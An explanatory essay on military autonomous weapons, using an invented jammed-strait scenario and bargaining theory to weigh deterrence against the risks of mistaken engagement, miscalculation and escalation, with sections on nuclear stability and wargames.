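# Military AI autonomy fielded ahead of doctrine and allied rules: deterrence, miscalculation and escalation

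## What the terms mean and how the problem arises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have arguably had such weapons for decades. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones by the million and jam each other's radios, has given armed forces a reason to want many more autonomous weapons quickly. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and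 drone capabilities*.

Hegseth sees that gap as a reason to hurry. It also means that a force can own such machines before deciding who may let them fire, and before agreeing on that with its allies. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and in November 2026 its members extended the talks by two years, as A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

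### A strait with the radios jammed

Suppose two rival navies, Blue and Red, each keep half a dozen armed uncrewed boats along a disputed line in a strait. The boats pass within a few kilometres of each other every day. A frigate from Green, an ally of Blue, sails behind Blue's boats on the same data network, so its crew sees the boats' radar data. One morning the radio links fail. Red is probably jamming them, though a technical fault would look much the same for the first few minutes. Blue's operators ashore lose video and control, but the boats keep moving. The last picture on Green's screens shows a Red boat turning towards Blue's line.

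Blue's commander does not know what his boats can now detect. Red's commander cannot tell whether a person or a program is steering them. Green's captain does not know whether Blue has authorized the boats to fire, and is not sure her own government would let her help if they fired.

The strait example is invented, but diplomats have begun to work through similar cases. The UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops on air, land and sea scenarios alongside the CCW talks in 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Those scenarios raised questions about the laws of war. The strait example adds a rival who has to guess what he is looking at and an ally who has to decide whether to join in.

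### From remote control to choosing a target

How dangerous the silence is depends on how Blue built its boats and what it allows them to do.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person, who also steers and fires | The boat cannot attack |
| Remote control with terminal guidance | A person; software steers the last stretch | An attack already under way continues |
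| Human in the loop | Software may propose; a person must approve each engagement | No approval arrives, so the boat holds fire |
| Human on the loop | Software; a person watches and can stop an engagement | The boat can attack and nobody can stop it |
| No supervision | Software, within limits that people set before launch | Nothing changes |

The loop terms come from academic and policy debate. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that they are not universally agreed legal categories. The US military has its own terms, which Just Security roughly matches to the loops: a "semi-autonomous" weapon has a human in the loop, and an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. This section's opening definition of an autonomous weapon follows the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). That text dropped the word "human"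 before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

The central question is what it means to select a target. If Blue's operator marks three particular Red boats and the software works out how to reach them, a person has selected the targets, but if the order is to attack any Red boat in the strait, the software selects them. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction, counting a particular flotilla, but not a type of vessel, as a target group that an operator can choose. In September 2026, the chair of the CCW's expert group made nearly the same distinction, separating a formation that personnel have themselves identified from a class within which the system picks, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. His group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the United Nations (2026).

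The distinction between targets chosen by a person and targets chosen by a weapon becomes less clear once the targets move. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person chose them.

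A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its users allow. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The CCW chair's reading depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, while Just Security puts more weight on the choice to let it act. Lawyers will argue over which reading is better, but the difference also matters at sea, because Red can't tell from photographs of Blue's boats what Blue allows them to do.

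### Why jamming favours autonomy on board

A boat that loses its link must return, wait or decide for itself what to do. If it returns, Red has cleared the strait by jamming alone. If it waits, it burns fuel in a place Red knows, and it is an easy target unless someone has allowed it to defend itself. A commander who expects jamming therefore has a reason, long before any crisis, to buy boats that can continue the mission without a link.

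The link between a small drone and its pilot is the weak point, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, because a pilot who loses it can no longer steer the drone along the last stretch to the target. In Ukraine, jammed drones often go down before they arrive, so pilots have turned to software that steers by the onboard camera, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025). In many drones the software takes over for the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Once a drone has locked on, there is no link left for a $1.5 million jammer to break, according to the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press (2026).

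Steering the last 500 metres takes much less autonomy than choosing a target, though. How much autonomy a force needs under jamming depends on where in the flight the link fails. If it fails near the end, the pilot has already seen and chosen the target, and terminal guidance is enough. If Red can jam the whole strait, the link fails before anyone has seen a target, and only software on the boat can find one. Some drones in Ukraine avoid this problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and others fly to preset coordinates. But a cable limits range, and coordinates are little use against a moving boat.

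Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, so a boat operating on its own needs another way to find its position. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team's solution, a neural network that navigates using camera images. The weapon must also carry its own computing, because an enemy can cut the connection to a data centre. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* presents this argument and an objection from the AI company Anthropic, which sees a gradient between the data centre and the drone. On that view, forces will keep their machines connected whenever they can, because a better connection gives them more capable software. A boat's autonomy would then vary from hour to hour with the quality of its signal.

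Software that picks its own target has taken longer to reach the battlefield than software that steers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine vision still relied on an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may mark a change. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that Russian operators sent a drone towards a particular gas station and that its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The account relies on Ukrainian officers and on drone experts, some of whom had examined the wreckage. The chip company Nvidia confirmed that a computer photographed in drones of this type was its product, but the evidence for how the drone chose its target comes from the Ukrainian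 analysis. Even if every detail is correct, the software chose the target only if the target was a tank, which it selected from a class of objects. If the target was the gas station, people chose it and the software picked an aiming point. One expert quoted by Kramer called the drone "a preprogrammed tool".

Jamming also weakens human supervision. Human control is the ability of commanders and operators to understand, limit, direct and stop a system's use of force. An operator on the loop has full control while the communications link works. If the link is lost, the operator can no longer direct or stop the system and must rely on the limits set before launch, such as an area, a time or a list of target types. US policy requires designers to ensure that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within its commander's limits will either break off or request instructions, which a jammed boat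 cannot do.

### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not fire. Blue's headquarters might use one to sort every vessel in the strait by threat. Such software is already used on a large scale. Mother Jones reported that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. A decision-support system does not make a weapon autonomous, because a person still decides whether to shoot.

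It can still weaken human control. An officer who has four seconds for each recommendation formally approves it but may understand very little of it. The two kinds of system can also be linked in use, since the list that headquarters compiles in the morning can become the target profile that a boat carries out of radio range in the afternoon.

### Four ways for it to go wrong

The word "accident" fits best when nobody intended the event or aimed at anything, as when a Blue boat's rudder sticks and the boat rams a Red one. Writers often use the word more broadly, for anything bad that might happen in the strait.

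A mistaken engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. For example, Blue's boat might fire on a fishing vessel because the vessel's radar return fits the profile of a Red patrol craft. The software may have worked as its designers intended, but with a profile that was too loose. Red may also have contributed through jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) or decoys, which the Department of Defense lists among the causes of weapon failure, along with coding errors and human error.

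Miscalculation is a person's decision based on a false belief about capabilities, intentions or the likely response. Red's commander sees the shot, wrongly assumes Blue's capital ordered it, and shells the boats' base. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, treats this as a central danger of such machines because the other side is more likely to read an error as an attack in a tense moment.

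Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act crosses a line that the attacker did not know the opponent held. It can happen even when every machine works as intended. Suppose Red deliberately sinks an uncrewed Blue boat, reckoning that the loss of a boat with no one aboard matters little, but Blue's cabinet has privately resolved to treat any sinking as an act of war. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, on whom The Forge draws, held that rivals keep a conflict limited by respecting thresholds both recognise. Navies have had centuries to form such habits about crewed ships, but very little time to form them about uncrewed ones.

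People treat these as one problem because one can set off another, but they need different remedies. Better sensors would protect the fishing vessel, for example, but would not reveal an unannounced red line.

### What doctrine, orders and tests each do

Doctrine is an armed force's authoritative guidance on how it fights, including who may decide what. Blue's doctrine might require a boat that has been without a link for ten minutes to return home, and name the officer who may order otherwise. Rules of engagement are narrower and change faster. They are the orders for a particular operation on when, where and against whom a force may shoot, and a typical one is "Do not fire unless fired upon." A crew interprets that rule on the spot, but for an uncrewed boat somebody has to define "fired upon" in terms of sensor readings beforehand and accept the consequences.

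Validation means showing by test, exercise or combat use that a system does what its users need under stated conditions. If a boat hits nine targets out of ten on a quiet range, that validates it for quiet ranges but not for the strait, which is a contested environment, meaning an area where an opponent jams, deceives or attacks the sensors, links and navigation that a system needs. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to keep requirements for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequately predictable target selection. Negotiators later removed the predictability requirement under American and Russian pressure, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Washington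 Post.

Proof that a system works also goes out of date. The Estonian engineers in IEEE Spectrum's account found an earlier device obsolete within three months because the jamming had changed. Someone therefore has to keep checking systems after deployment, but three of ten officials on US military AI projects told government auditors that they did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs, KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

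Doctrine lag is the time between fielding a capability (putting it into operational use) and having settled, trained guidance for using it. Blue's crews do not learn from a successful test who may release the boats or what to do when the boats stop communicating. Blue can shorten its test programme by buying more test days. Writing guidance, teaching it and finding its errors in exercises takes longer, and money helps less.

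### What Green needs to know

Interoperability is the ability of allied forces to act together, which depends on their equipment, their procedures and their authority to use force. Green's frigate has radios and data formats that match Blue's, but the two navies may not have agreed on a signal for "our boats have lost their link", or on whether Green may take over a boat that Blue can no longer reach.

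Authority is an even harder problem. Each state has an authority threshold, the level of human approval it requires before a system may use force. Suppose that Green requires a human in the loop, while Blue accepts a human on the loop. Green's radar supplies a track, and Blue's boat attacks the target without anyone in either navy approving the shot. Green's captain cannot determine from the bridge whether Green has broken its own rules, and this question will come up more often as the two networks become better integrated. Allies also cannot count on interpreting the same words in the same way. Turkey, a NATO member, told the CCW experts in September 2026 that references to human judgment and control should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

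### Three claims to test

The argument over fielding these weapons quickly comes down to three claims.

1. Rapid validation raises deterrence credibility, meaning how far an opponent believes that the defender can and will carry out a threatened response.
2. Rapid validation raises the risk of escalation when doctrine lags behind it.
3. Shared allied rules reduce that risk.

All three claims could be true at once, and each depends on a step that is easy to overlook. For deterrence to work, Red has to see Blue's proof, believe it, and take it as evidence of Blue's will as well as its engineering. A demonstration that impresses Blue's own defence ministry may never reach Red's commander, or he may learn from it mainly which frequencies to jam.

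According to the claim about escalation, the danger comes from fielding autonomous systems before doctrine and allied rules are ready. To test this, one would compare forces that have the same systems but different guidance. If a force with excellent doctrine had the same problems, the cause would be the speed or opacity of the systems, and delaying deployment until the doctrine was written would not help much.

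Shared rules would let Green's captain know what Blue's silent boats may do, but Red wouldn't know unless somebody told Red. A rule strict enough to keep Green from entering a fight by mistake might also persuade Red that Green would not fight at all.

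## Theory: how proven autonomy can deter attack and start a war by mistake

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so two governments that understood their chances should usually prefer a deal. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and A and B would suffer losses from war equal to shares c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

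That range can vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. If both players feel certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. According to Fearon, rational states can disagree this way because each has private information about its own forces and will, and reasons to lie about them. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, so its rival discounts such claims, including true ones. In Fearon's model, an announcement that carries no penalty for the sender does not change the risk of war. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it.

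### What a demonstration can change

Suppose Blue invites the world's press to watch its boats find and sink moving targets with every radio in the area jammed. A navy with unreliable boats would hesitate to do this because the press would film any failure. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of what the boats can do than a ministry's press release.

In an invented example, Red gains 1 if an attack on Blue's line succeeds, loses 2 if it fails, and gets 0 if it does not attack. If Red believes that Blue's defence works with probability q, the expected value of an attack is (1 − q) − 2q, or 1 − 3q, so Red attacks only if q is below 1/3. Before the demonstration, Red puts q at 0.25, which gives an attack an expected value of 0.25. The demonstration raises Red's estimate to 0.5, so the expected value falls to −0.5 and Red does not attack.

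To deter Red, a demonstration has to greatly increase q, Red's belief that the boats work. By Bayes' rule, raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 takes a result that is three times as likely if the boats work as it is if they don't. A trial in which outsiders choose the weather and the jamming might be that informative, but a demonstration on Blue's own range probably isn't. If good boats would pass it 90% of the time and bad boats, with enough rehearsal, 80%, then a pass raises q only to about 0.27, and Red still attacks. The value Red places on the strait matters too. If the strait is worth 3 to Red, it attacks whenever q is below 0.6, so even a demonstration that raises q to 0.5 doesn't stop it.

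A demonstration is also better evidence of ability than of will. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a state can show will. It can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that its leaders would be punished at home for breaking. Cheap machines are a poor way to sink costs. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two mechanisms and tested all four in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only one, which Quek calls reducible costs, could do so when they were low. Six boats that Blue can replace by next month are much weaker evidence that it has something to lose in the strait than a frigate with two hundred sailors aboard.

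### Why states hide what they have, and why software is hard to show

In 1904, Japan had good reason to rate its army more highly than Russia did. Its intelligence service knew the weak points of Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own troops. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Fearon treats this disagreement as a major cause of the war because it led Russia to refuse a compromise. Japan could have tried to correct the Russian estimate, but explaining where Russia was weak would have shown Russia what to fix.

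Blue has the same problem, and it is worse because its boats' performance depends on how they recognize a target. If the public trial lets Red design a decoy that cuts the defence's real chance of working from 0.5 to 0.3, Red will understand the defence very well and will attack it.

Even a government that wants to be open will find it hard to show what software its weapons run. Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the only difference between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may be a box ticked on a screen. No state would let others inspect its weapons' code, and if one did, its engineers could change the code back within minutes of the inspection. Altmann and Sauer raise this as a problem for verifying a ban, but it is equally a problem for deterrence. Although Red can count Blue's boats by satellite, it can't tell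 whether those in the strait run the software version that did so well in the trial.

Blue can partly solve this problem by showing results instead of code, repeatedly and under conditions it does not control. Combat is the hardest proof to fake, but needing it conflicts with the aim of avoiding a war.

### Commitment, and threats that leave something to chance

Thomas Schelling addressed the problem of will by arguing that a state can gain by giving up its own choices. If Red suspects that Blue's cabinet would lose its nerve after the first shot, Red may gamble on it. Red can't count on that if Blue's boats have orders to fire on anything that crosses the line, even if the cabinet wavers. An article in War on the Rocks takes this argument to its extreme, proposing that the United States may need an AI-based system with predetermined responses to direct its strategic forces because its leaders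 might not have time to act. But a commitment deters only if the rival knows about it, and few commitments are harder for a rival to see than a software setting.

Schelling also described the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state cannot credibly threaten to start a ruinous war on purpose, but it can credibly take steps that make an accidental one more likely and leave its rival to decide whether to go on. Sending armed boats into a jammed strait is one such step. On this reasoning, the possibility of error is part of what frightens Red, so a perfectly reliable fleet would frighten it less.

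The manoeuvre assumes that whoever runs the risk has some idea of its size. Blue doesn't know how its own software and Red's will react to each other, so it may run a one-in-ten risk when it means to run one in a hundred. According to an essay on Schelling and AI, also in War on the Rocks, faster machines and shorter decision times make a crisis between nuclear powers depend more on chance. Costly signals have this drawback even without AI. Fearon notes that they can increase the danger of war by miscalculation, since the most convincing action available is often one that creates a real risk of war.

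### Speed and the reason to fire first

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, based his 2019 article *When Speed Kills* on two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. Seeking speed tends to reduce human control, because a force that waits for a person's approval loses some of its speed. Competition adds to the pressure to delegate. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, but he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might make it reconsider.

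Altmann and Sauer consider two such forces close together in a crisis. The software would have to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, perhaps by firing before it lost the means to fire. Sunlight glinting off metal might look like a rocket flame. There were similar false alarms in the Cold War, including one caused by sunlight reflected off clouds, but people had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. People would not have that time if the forces were boats a few kilometres apart.

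Altmann and Sauer also expect deliberate surprise attacks to become more common. An attacker that sends machines risks no crews, the machines may be cheap, and a swarm coming from many directions is hard to stop. They accept that a low price alone does not make a weapon more likely to be used, and that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an opponent without autonomous weapons. Both belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, and they wrote when, by their own account, such weapons were not yet operational. Their escalation scenario is a deduction, and it is fairly sound if both sides have programmed their machines to fire at the first sign of trouble.

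An uncrewed boat doesn't require that order, though. It has no crew to save, so it can hold fire longer than a frigate can. If Blue has bought enough boats, it can let Red shoot first, study what happened and then decide. The blog Isegoria reproduces a passage, probably Schelling's, which argues that a nuclear power able to wait a few minutes on ambiguous evidence allows its enemy to wait as well. The passage adds that forces may need to be numerous to make waiting possible. On this view, the large numbers of cheap weapons that worry Altmann and Sauer are a reason for calm. Which view is right about the strait depends on how many boats Blue can lose and what its doctrine lets the surviving boats do.

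### Programs that react to programs

Two navies' autonomous boats can start a fight that neither navy programmed. Suppose Blue programs its boats to switch on their fire-control radar as a warning whenever a Red boat comes within a kilometre, and Red programs its boats to treat fire-control radar as the start of an attack and shoot. Each navy might test its own rule and find no problem, because the fight starts only when the two rules interact.

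Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, called the result a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs helped to drive share prices down. Altmann and Sauer add a case from 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One seller noticed before anyone bought the book. In the flash crash, circuit breakers set up by the authorities suspended trading. Rival navies in a strait have no equivalent mechanism to stop the shooting, and they do not share their software so that it can be tested together beforehand.

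The comparison with markets has a limit, because boats move far more slowly than prices, which can change in microseconds. Missiles take time to fly, magazines run empty, and the next wave has to come from a port where people work. Software on its own could start something more like a flash skirmish, a few minutes of firing that two governments then have to interpret. The skirmish could still lead to a long war, especially if it damaged something one side needed for its nuclear command.

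### An apology that costs nothing

Captains have long used manoeuvres to send messages. When a crewed destroyer turns towards another ship, somebody ordered the turn, but Blue's uncrewed boat may turn because of an order, a navigation fault, Red's own jamming, or a search pattern that happens to look like an attack.

Blue can tell Red afterwards that the machine malfunctioned. By Fearon's logic this is cheap talk, because Blue would say the same after a deliberate attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise notes that it is hard to signal that an event was an accident when software is involved. To be believed, Blue would have to do something that a guilty navy would avoid, such as withdrawing the whole fleet or handing over its records. Altmann and Sauer propose "glass boxes" on weapons, which would keep secure logs of the data passing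 between machine and operator, so that a state could show after a suspicious incident who had decided what. They designed the boxes for treaty inspections, but the logs would also help Blue support a truthful claim of malfunction. If the boat had been jammed, however, its log would contain very little.

### Risking machines instead of people

Moral hazard is the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else bears the loss. The Forge applies the idea to uncrewed weapons, using cases from the past decade. In February 2018 Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace. According to The Forge, it probably would not have tried this with a crewed aircraft. Israel shot the drone down and bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk surveillance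 drone, apparently expecting little retaliation. President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States responded with cyberattacks.

The two cases involve different temptations. In 2018 Iran took a risk with its own drone, which is close to moral hazard in the strict sense. In 2019 it judged that shooting at an opponent's drone was safe and miscalculated how angry the owner would be. Both readings rest on inferences about what Iranian leaders were thinking. The aircraft were piloted remotely, so the cases are evidence about the absence of a crew, with little bearing on autonomy.

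However, war games suggest that governments retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Uncrewed forces may therefore have more incidents that are each less dangerous. If there were twice as many incidents and each was half as likely to escalate, the total risk would stay about the same.

### After the successful test

A successful test changes Blue's beliefs as well as Red's. Horowitz (2026) describes a common cycle in which people first overestimate a new technology, then lose faith in it while it keeps improving, and finally learn roughly what it can do. He expects the greatest danger in the early period, when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before its reliability problems are solved. People who trust a machine too much stop looking for its mistakes. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that this overconfidence was most likely among people with a little knowledge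 and experience of AI. A navy that fields boats straight after a successful trial, before it has written the guidance and trained the crews, will have many such people.

Horowitz calls his model notional and accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, skip the hype. Still, in Fearon's bargaining game, a test that convinces only the side that ran it is worse than no test. Suppose the test leaves Blue 90% sure that it would win, while Red, unconvinced, puts its own chances at 75%. With $100 at stake and war costing each side $20, Blue will accept no less than $70 and Red no less than $55. Together they want at least $125, so no peaceful split of the $100 can satisfy both. If Red had also believed the test, it would have preferred almost any split to fighting.

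### A year in the strait

Invented numbers can also illustrate the risk of a war by mistake. Suppose Blue's and Red's boats have 500 close encounters a year, and one encounter in 10,000 leads to a mistaken engagement. The chance of at least one mistaken engagement in a year is then 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%. Suppose also that 20% of such incidents escalate if the two sides have no agreed procedures for handling them, and 5% if they do.

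| Mistaken engagements | At least one in a year | Yearly escalation risk, no agreed procedures | Yearly escalation risk, agreed procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.24% |
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 39% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The last two columns count at most one incident a year. This makes little difference at the lower error rate, but at the higher one a second and third incident are quite likely. If each incident could escalate, the figures would rise to about 9.5% and 2.5%.

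If Red would otherwise have attacked about once in fifty years, the demonstration removes a 2% yearly risk of deliberate war, which Blue can weigh against these risks of war by mistake. If both kinds of war are equally bad, an error rate of one in 10,000 encounters leaves Blue safer overall, even without agreed procedures for handling a mistake. At one in 1,000, Blue is much less safe without those procedures, and about as safe as before or slightly less safe with them. The case for fielding the boats therefore depends on the error rate, which takes thousands of trials to establish, and on whether Blue and Red have agreed on such procedures.

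The model treats encounters as independent, but boats with the same software share the same faults, so mistakes would cluster, making bad days rarer but worse. It holds the error rate and the chance of escalation constant, although both would probably rise together in a crisis, when jamming is heaviest and people are most tense. It also ignores the possibility that bolder commanders would add encounters, or that Red would provoke errors on purpose to learn how the boats respond. Finally, it omits crewed ships, whose sailors make mistakes too, so it cannot show whether the boats are more dangerous than the ships they replace.

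### Nuclear forces

Strategists call a nuclear balance stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. This stability depends on second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines that would survive an attack and could retaliate. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that many sensors, AI to process their data, and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile nuclear forces at risk. Altmann and Sauer add that if swarms could reach a nuclear force's antennas and launchers, its owner would be more nervous even if the other side neither intended such a strike nor believed it would work.

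Horowitz (2026) thinks hunting mobile missiles and submarines is harder than it sounds. To disarm a country with missiles on trucks, an attacker would have to track all the trucks at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Tracking submarines would take a vast number of sensors, with better batteries than exist, in water that blocks most communication. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* describes a problem with disabling the other side's command network instead. Nobody can rehearse a cyberattack on a real nuclear network without risking a nuclear war, so the attacker would have to rely entirely on a method it had never tried.

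Fast conventional fighting could also make nuclear forces less stable. A government that fears losing within hours may plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, or give local commanders authority to fire. Horowitz replies that nuclear plans already assume a conventional disaster, so a faster one changes less than it seems to. He makes an exception for countries that run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, where an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

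The most familiar worry is about AI in early-warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a warning of American missiles as a malfunction. An AI early-warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones, and an officer who trusted it might not dismiss a false alarm as Petrov did. Yet a system that detected real launches sooner would give leaders more time to think. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a three-way competition in which each power is rapidly adding AI to its nuclear infrastructure and none has agreed on what human control means in practice.

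### When uncertainty makes leaders careful

Horowitz (2026) observes that much of the alarm about AI and escalation assumes that armed forces will act against their own habits. Officers want weapons that work. Leaders dislike losing control over decisions about escalation, and the US military is already adopting AI more slowly because it is hard to validate in critical systems. People also make fatal errors when they are tired or angry, and software might prevent some of them. Horowitz therefore considers it plausible that a risky and poorly understood technology could make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms and where they keep people. His narrower prediction is that the more confident a nuclear state is that its forces would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

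Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that uncertainty protects both sides. AI can help those who hide and deceive as well as those who search, so a state planning a disarming strike may never be sure that its sensors are showing it real targets.

The attack example helps show where that should hold. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, Red was deterred only if it thought the defence at least one-third likely to work. If failure means nuclear retaliation and a loss of 100, a probability of about 1% is enough to deter Red, so almost any uncertainty about the defence will do. If failure means losing one cheap boat, a loss of 0.1, Red attacks unless it is more than 91% sure that the defence works. Uncertainty should therefore make leaders very careful about nuclear first strikes and hardly careful at all about attacking an uncrewed boat. The two camps are often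 talking about different levels of conflict, and they disagree most about how easily a low-level fight escalates to a high-level one.

They also disagree about who decides. Leaders need time to be cautious, but Altmann and Sauer describe software that makes choices in a split second, under limits that somebody set months before. If leaders respond to uncertainty by setting tight limits, those limits will still restrain the software, unless a rival's speed has already pushed the leaders to loosen them. Horowitz himself expects states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more drawn to automation than the United States. He also suspects that autocrats, who distrust their own soldiers, may come to prefer machines.

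Finally, Horowitz differs from Altmann and Sauer on what people can learn from experience. In Horowitz's life cycle, people eventually learn what their systems can do, but this takes years of use and a technology that changes slowly enough to learn. Altmann and Sauer doubt that anyone could learn the relevant lesson in peacetime, because the behaviour that matters appears only when two hostile forces meet. Horowitz concedes that evidence from real nuclear forces cannot yet settle the argument.

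## Crisis games with human players and with language models

Real crises have so far provided little evidence to settle these arguments, so researchers run wargames. Players take the roles of governments or commanders, read about an invented crisis and choose what to do. An umpire or a set of rules determines the consequences, and the players choose again. In recent years, researchers have also used language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, as some of the players.

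A single game is useful mainly for showing what might go wrong. It can't show how often that would happen or what caused it, because the same players might act differently on another day. To find causes, organisers have to run the same crisis many times and change one thing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, designed its early 2023 games this way, according to its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. Red's commander is similarly unsure about the AI in Blue's boats.

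### Uncrewed forces in human hands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published by RAND, an American research organisation, drew on one wargame with AI and autonomous systems. In that game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation among human players, which Altmann and Sauer had deduced could happen. But the designers of such a game decide how fast the imagined machines react, so slower machines might have produced a different outcome.

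The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. Letting a machine decide when to fire is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and people may well find such threats convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. However, an experimenter can simply tell participants that a machine is in charge, while Red, in the strait, would have to take Blue's word for it.

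RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The second finding matters most to allies. If both are right, Blue could replace its crewed frigates with uncrewed boats and deter Red less, while Green remained reassured and did not notice that the deterrent it relied on had weakened.

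Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) helps explain why a crew might deter an attack. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, summarizes his finding that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. This lower risk of escalation also makes drones weaker deterrents, because Red has less to fear from sinking an uncrewed boat than from sinking a frigate.

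A comparison between two versions of a game, like Lin-Greenberg's, is better evidence than a single game because both versions are artificial in the same ways. If players are too relaxed because nobody will really die, they are probably too relaxed in both versions, so the difference between the versions may still be real. Its size is less certain, and it may be larger in a real crisis because a game can hardly reproduce public anger over a dead crew.

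Lin-Greenberg studied how people decide whether to retaliate in cases involving remotely piloted aircraft, and autonomy could change the result. If Red sinks one of Blue's boats and the other five return fire under standing orders, they do so before Blue's cabinet can choose restraint. The finding should apply best to boats that hold fire when they lose their link, and least to boats with permission to defend one another.

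### A drone attack on the Baltic

Kunertova's report draws on a closed workshop in Washington, part of a project that the Atlantic Council, a think tank, ran with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist. Policy experts and scholars considered a scenario in which many AI-enabled drones carried out a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region. They ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory each seemed.

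Diplomacy and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving the drones' electronics) tended to come first, often together. Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers followed. The participants saw economic sanctions as a medium-term tool. The seventh option was a nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The participants judged it the least likely and most escalatory option, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

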